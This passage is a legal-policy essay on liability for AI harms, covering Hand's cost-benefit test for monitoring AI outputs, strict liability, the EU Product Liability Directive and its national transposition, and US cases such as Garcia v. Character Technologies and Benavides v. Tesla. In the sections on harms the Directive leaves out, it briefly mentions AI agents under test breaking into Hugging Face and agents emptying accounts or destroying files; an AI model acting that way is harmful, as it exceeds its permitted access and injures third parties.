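Learned Hand's test requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The test comes from a case about an absent overseer, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. The man employed to look after the barge had been away for 21 hours. Hand held that its owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and so had to bear part of the loss.

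Suppose it costs a company $40,000 a year to monitor an AI system that would otherwise cause an expected $60,000 of harm. The company has a duty to monitor if the monitor catches at least two-thirds of the harms in time to stop them, because the harm prevented is then at least equal to the cost. A monitor that catches 80% prevents $48,000 of harm, so the company must use it, but it has no duty to use one that catches only 53% and prevents $31,800.

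A company whose overseers miss half the harms could argue that it never needed overseers, which seems to reward bad monitoring. An injured person's lawyer will respond by pointing to the better monitoring the company could have had. The two rates used here describe the same imaginary reviewer, who catches 80% of harmful outputs when she objects readily and 53% when she grows reluctant. Her salary is the same either way. If she checks 10,000 outputs a year, objecting readily produces 990 false alarms. At $5 each, they add $4,950 to the cost of monitoring, and the total is still below the $48,000 of harm prevented. At $10 each, they would add $9,900, which would push the total above $48,000, and the company would no longer owe the monitoring.

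A company that relies on the 53% figure should also have to show where the figure came from. If the company never tested its reviewers, it doesn't know that monitoring would have failed, and a court has little reason to assume this in the company's favour.

Sometimes 53% is the best anyone can do. Then the company isn't negligent for leaving out the monitor, but it may be negligent for running the system. If the system brings $50,000 in benefits and causes $60,000 of harm each year, shutting it down costs less than the harm it prevents. Courts seldom condemn a whole product on these grounds, perhaps because total benefits are harder to estimate than the cost of one missing safeguard. Still, a court should accept bad monitoring as an excuse only after finding that better monitoring would have cost too much, and then that withdrawing the system would have too.

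### What changes when fault doesn't matter

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In its purest form, the company pays for all the harm its system causes, so its choice depends on the total cost of each option:

| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Catches 53% | $40,000 | $28,200 | $68,200 |
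| Catches 80% | $40,000 | $12,000 | $52,000 |

If the 80% monitor is available, the company has reason to use it under either rule. The company pays for the remaining $12,000 of harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence because the company took every precaution it was required to take.

The rules differ more when the best monitor catches 53%. The company won't monitor under either rule, but under negligence the victims bear the whole $60,000. Negligence also gives the company a reason not to look for a better monitor. If its engineers invented the 80% monitor, that would add $40,000 a year to its costs under negligence but save it $8,000 a year under strict liability. This is a strong argument for strict liability wherever methods of detecting harm are still immature, as they are for AI.

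Actual product liability is narrower than the table suggests, because the injured person must show that the product was defective. A skin-cancer detector that misses 6% of cancers might be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and therefore not be defective. In many American states, a person claiming defective design must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so much of Hand's comparison of costs still applies.

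### Watching a product after the sale

German courts have long required manufacturers to monitor their products after they reach customers. Under this part of negligence law, called the *Produktbeobachtungspflicht* (product-observation duty), a manufacturer must follow up complaints and look for signs of danger itself, for example in accident reports. In 1986, the Federal Court of Justice applied the duty in a case about a motorcycle that could become unstable when fitted with another company's fairing. The manufacturer of a general-purpose AI model could face a similar argument about the products that others commonly build on it.

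A manufacturer that discovers a danger must react, but it doesn't always have to pay for a repair. In 2008, the same court rejected a claim that the maker of electrically adjustable nursing beds should pay to refit them. A warning was enough because the people responsible for the beds could act on it.

American law is more cautious. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many state courts consult, recognises a duty to warn after sale if a reasonable seller would give a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people in danger, who are probably unaware of the risk, and give them a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. AECL plainly owed hospitals a warning about the Therac-25 by this standard once patients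 had been burned.

The *Restatement* doesn't usually require sellers to monitor their products constantly, because that would cost too much, though it makes an exception for prescription drugs and medical devices. Cost is a good reason to excuse a company that has sold a million ladders, but not one whose chatbot runs on its own servers, where every failure leaves a record. A CT vendor is somewhere in between, since hospitals may have good reasons not to send it patients' scans.

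Repairs have become cheaper too. Htin proposes that a developer should be found negligent if it fails to patch a vulnerability discovered after release, much as a carmaker would be for failing to issue a recall, and points out that an update over the internet costs far less than a recall. If a fix takes $30,000 of engineering and a thousand hospitals install it remotely, it costs $30 per hospital. Sending a technician would cost $2,000 per hospital. Hand's test could require the remote update without requiring the technician visits.

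### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. It treats an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. Only human beings can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work.

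A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A list of warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable mistakes, including lapses in concentration and the behaviour of children.

According to the Directive's preamble, if a learning system can start behaving in ways its maker didn't expect, the maker should still pay for any harm that results. This makes Matthias's argument matter much less in practice, because the patient doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted what the system did.

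Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. A developer might claim that nobody could have discovered its system's behaviour, while an injured patient might reply that the defect was the decision to let the system change without testing each change. The patient's argument seems better, but courts will have to decide.

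Ignorance alone is no defence, because a manufacturer is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. That includes new knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. A vendor therefore can't protect itself by not reading research about failures on unfamiliar scanners.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer normally avoids liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, from a substantial modification it made or authorised, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates, directly or through another company, counts as having control. It has no general duty to supply updates, but it may have to pay if their absence makes the product unsafe. It can avoid liability for a missing update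 if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it.

These rules write much of the claim about authors into law. They would cover a CT tool that was safe when the hospital bought it but became unsafe after the vendor retrained it. The hospital could be liable as a manufacturer if it retrained the tool without the vendor's consent, substantially changed its purpose or risks, and put it into service.

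### Proving what went wrong inside the system

The patient's family may not know why the tool missed the bleed. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to compile documents that don't yet exist. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists product monitoring data among the evidence a court could demand under Germany's draft law.

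If the vendor refuses to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It presumes the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, including a rule that requires it to keep logs. If the family gets the evidence but the technology is too complex for them to prove that the tool was defective or that the defect caused the injury, they need only show that the point they can't prove is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut each presumption.

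Good monitoring records could therefore help the family win, which gives a vendor some reason to keep fewer of them. But a vendor without records would struggle to rebut a presumption, and missing logs could create one. On balance, the Directive probably encourages record-keeping, at least where other laws already require logs.

The radiologist's mistake wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes the family. When a defect and a third party's act or omission both cause the injury, the manufacturer remains liable for the whole loss, though national law may let it recover part from the hospital. The same rule applies when a hacker exploits a security hole.

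### Harms the Directive leaves out

An applicant whose accent lowered her score can't claim under the Directive, because it doesn't cover discrimination. It also doesn't cover financial losses unless they result from an injury or from damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's terms, which make customers bear its AI agent's losses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only empties their savings account, which is the more likely harm for many agents.

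The Directive doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, because the victim was a company and the attack came from agents under test. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A member of the public would have a stronger claim if an agent that was already a commercial product destroyed their private files.

Volunteers are mostly protected from liability, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Putting such code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as marketing it. The CT vendor would be liable for the defective library it built into its tool, but the volunteer who wrote the library would not. This puts the cost on the business that could test the whole product and charge for doing so.

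The exemption is harder to apply to a company that publishes an AI model for free, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity. If the company releases the model to attract customers to its paid services, a court might treat the release as part of its business. The company could argue that it earned nothing from the model itself.

A volunteer covered by the exemption has no liability under the Directive to disclaim. A commercial developer can't use the MIT Licence to avoid liability to an injured person, because no contract can limit that liability. A manufacturer may agree not to recover compensation from a small software firm whose component it uses, but the injured person can still sue both.

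### Putting the Directive into national law

EU countries must write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and many were behind schedule that autumn. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. It left out Germany, which had published its new Act a week earlier. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Ireland hadn't published a draft, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

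A directive generally can't impose obligations on a private company until national law does so. If a country misses the deadline to adopt it, judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. Otherwise, someone injured there may have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for its delay.

National versions will also differ. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have made the presumptions easier to obtain by dropping the word "excessive" from the difficulties a claimant must face. German courts can order third parties to disclose evidence, including suppliers and the authorities that police products. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that these third parties may withhold trade secrets, and that the court doesn't presume a defect if they refuse to disclose. A disclosure order could still help a family whose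 vendor knows less about a failure than its supplier does.

Britain isn't bound by the Directive, apart from special arrangements for Northern Ireland. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products there too. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects a final report in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

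### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who needed to prove fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

On 22 October 2026, Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

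Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act regulates companies but gives injured people no right to damages. The other side's phone charger example is also weak, because the new product rules already treat AI that injures someone much as they treat a charger that does. The gap remains for people who must prove fault, such as the rejected applicant, the customer who lost money and the company that an experimental agent attacked. A revived directive would help most if it focused on them.

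Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* adds that omitting mandatory human oversight of a high-risk system is now a crime if it endangers life or safety.

### What American courts have decided

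American courts are working out the law on AI developers case by case, and some cases end before a court decides who was at fault. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Design and ideas may be hard to separate. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that basic features of chatbots, including their human-like manner and memory for personal details, encourage emotional attachment. These features seem like design choices, but they affect users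 through what the chatbot writes.

A jury will draw that line in this case only if the settlement fell through. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The terms are confidential, and other suits against the company were still pending in June, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* on OpenClassActions, a litigation-tracking website. The May 2025 ruling can guide other judges but doesn't bind them, and it didn't decide whether the app was defective.

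*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his dropped phone, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

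Although the driver admitted he wasn't watching the road, the jury also held Tesla responsible for a defective design and inadequate warnings. An author therefore can't count on liability falling only on the inattentive human, as the criminal charge fell on Uber's safety driver. But one verdict doesn't show how juries usually divide responsibility.

Authors can also be sued over discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could face a discrimination claim as an agent of the employers who used it. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

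Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Air Canada was the deployer, so the case doesn't determine what a chatbot's author owes. But a company whose AI agent books the wrong flight or breaks into a server would have trouble using the same defence.

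### Should authors pay without fault?

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability for rare, unforeseeable harms would make innovation more expensive and could stifle open-source development. Negligence would protect developers from liability if they take reasonable care. Htin also argues that, because AI systems change after release, a continuing duty to monitor them is more suitable than a single test for defects.

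The European rules address part of this. They exempt non-commercial open source, and they cover a product for as long as its manufacturer controls it, so strict liability doesn't have to depend on a single test at the time of sale. The worry about innovation is more serious. Suppose a diagnostic tool is worth $500,000 a year to patients and causes $60,000 of harm, but the vendor makes only $50,000 from it. If the vendor has to pay for all the harm and can't raise its price, it will withdraw a tool that does much more good than harm. Requiring proof of a defect reduces this problem, because the vendor then doesn't pay for every bad outcome.

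A safe harbour for developers who follow a recognised standard could protect a company that has every required document but doesn't know how many harmful outputs its overseers catch. Htin would accept compliance with such a standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If lawmakers want to offer this protection, they should at least make it depend on a measured detection rate.

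Htin also cites the principle, made famous by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer is usually in that position when the model is faulty, because fixing the fault once costs less than having every hospital guard against it. A hospital that gives a radiologist an impossible quota can prevent the resulting harm most cheaply itself. The principle therefore supports strict liability for authors when a defective product injures someone, and negligence claims against deployers who use a sound product badly.

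A right to compensation is worth little, however, if the company that owes it is insolvent or has no assets in Europe. Insurers can spread the cost of rare accidents, and they may charge less to developers who monitor their systems well. But they may refuse cover if they know too little about AI to set a price. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has asked its government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and perhaps a privately financed compensation fund.

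A single large claim threatens small developers most. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and builds software with an AI coding tool, was about to give a first app to outside testers. The article argues that the new product liability rules matter more to such small developers than the AI Act does. This is plausible because a one-person business that sells an app is as liable for a defect as a large company, and may have nobody but the author to check the code.
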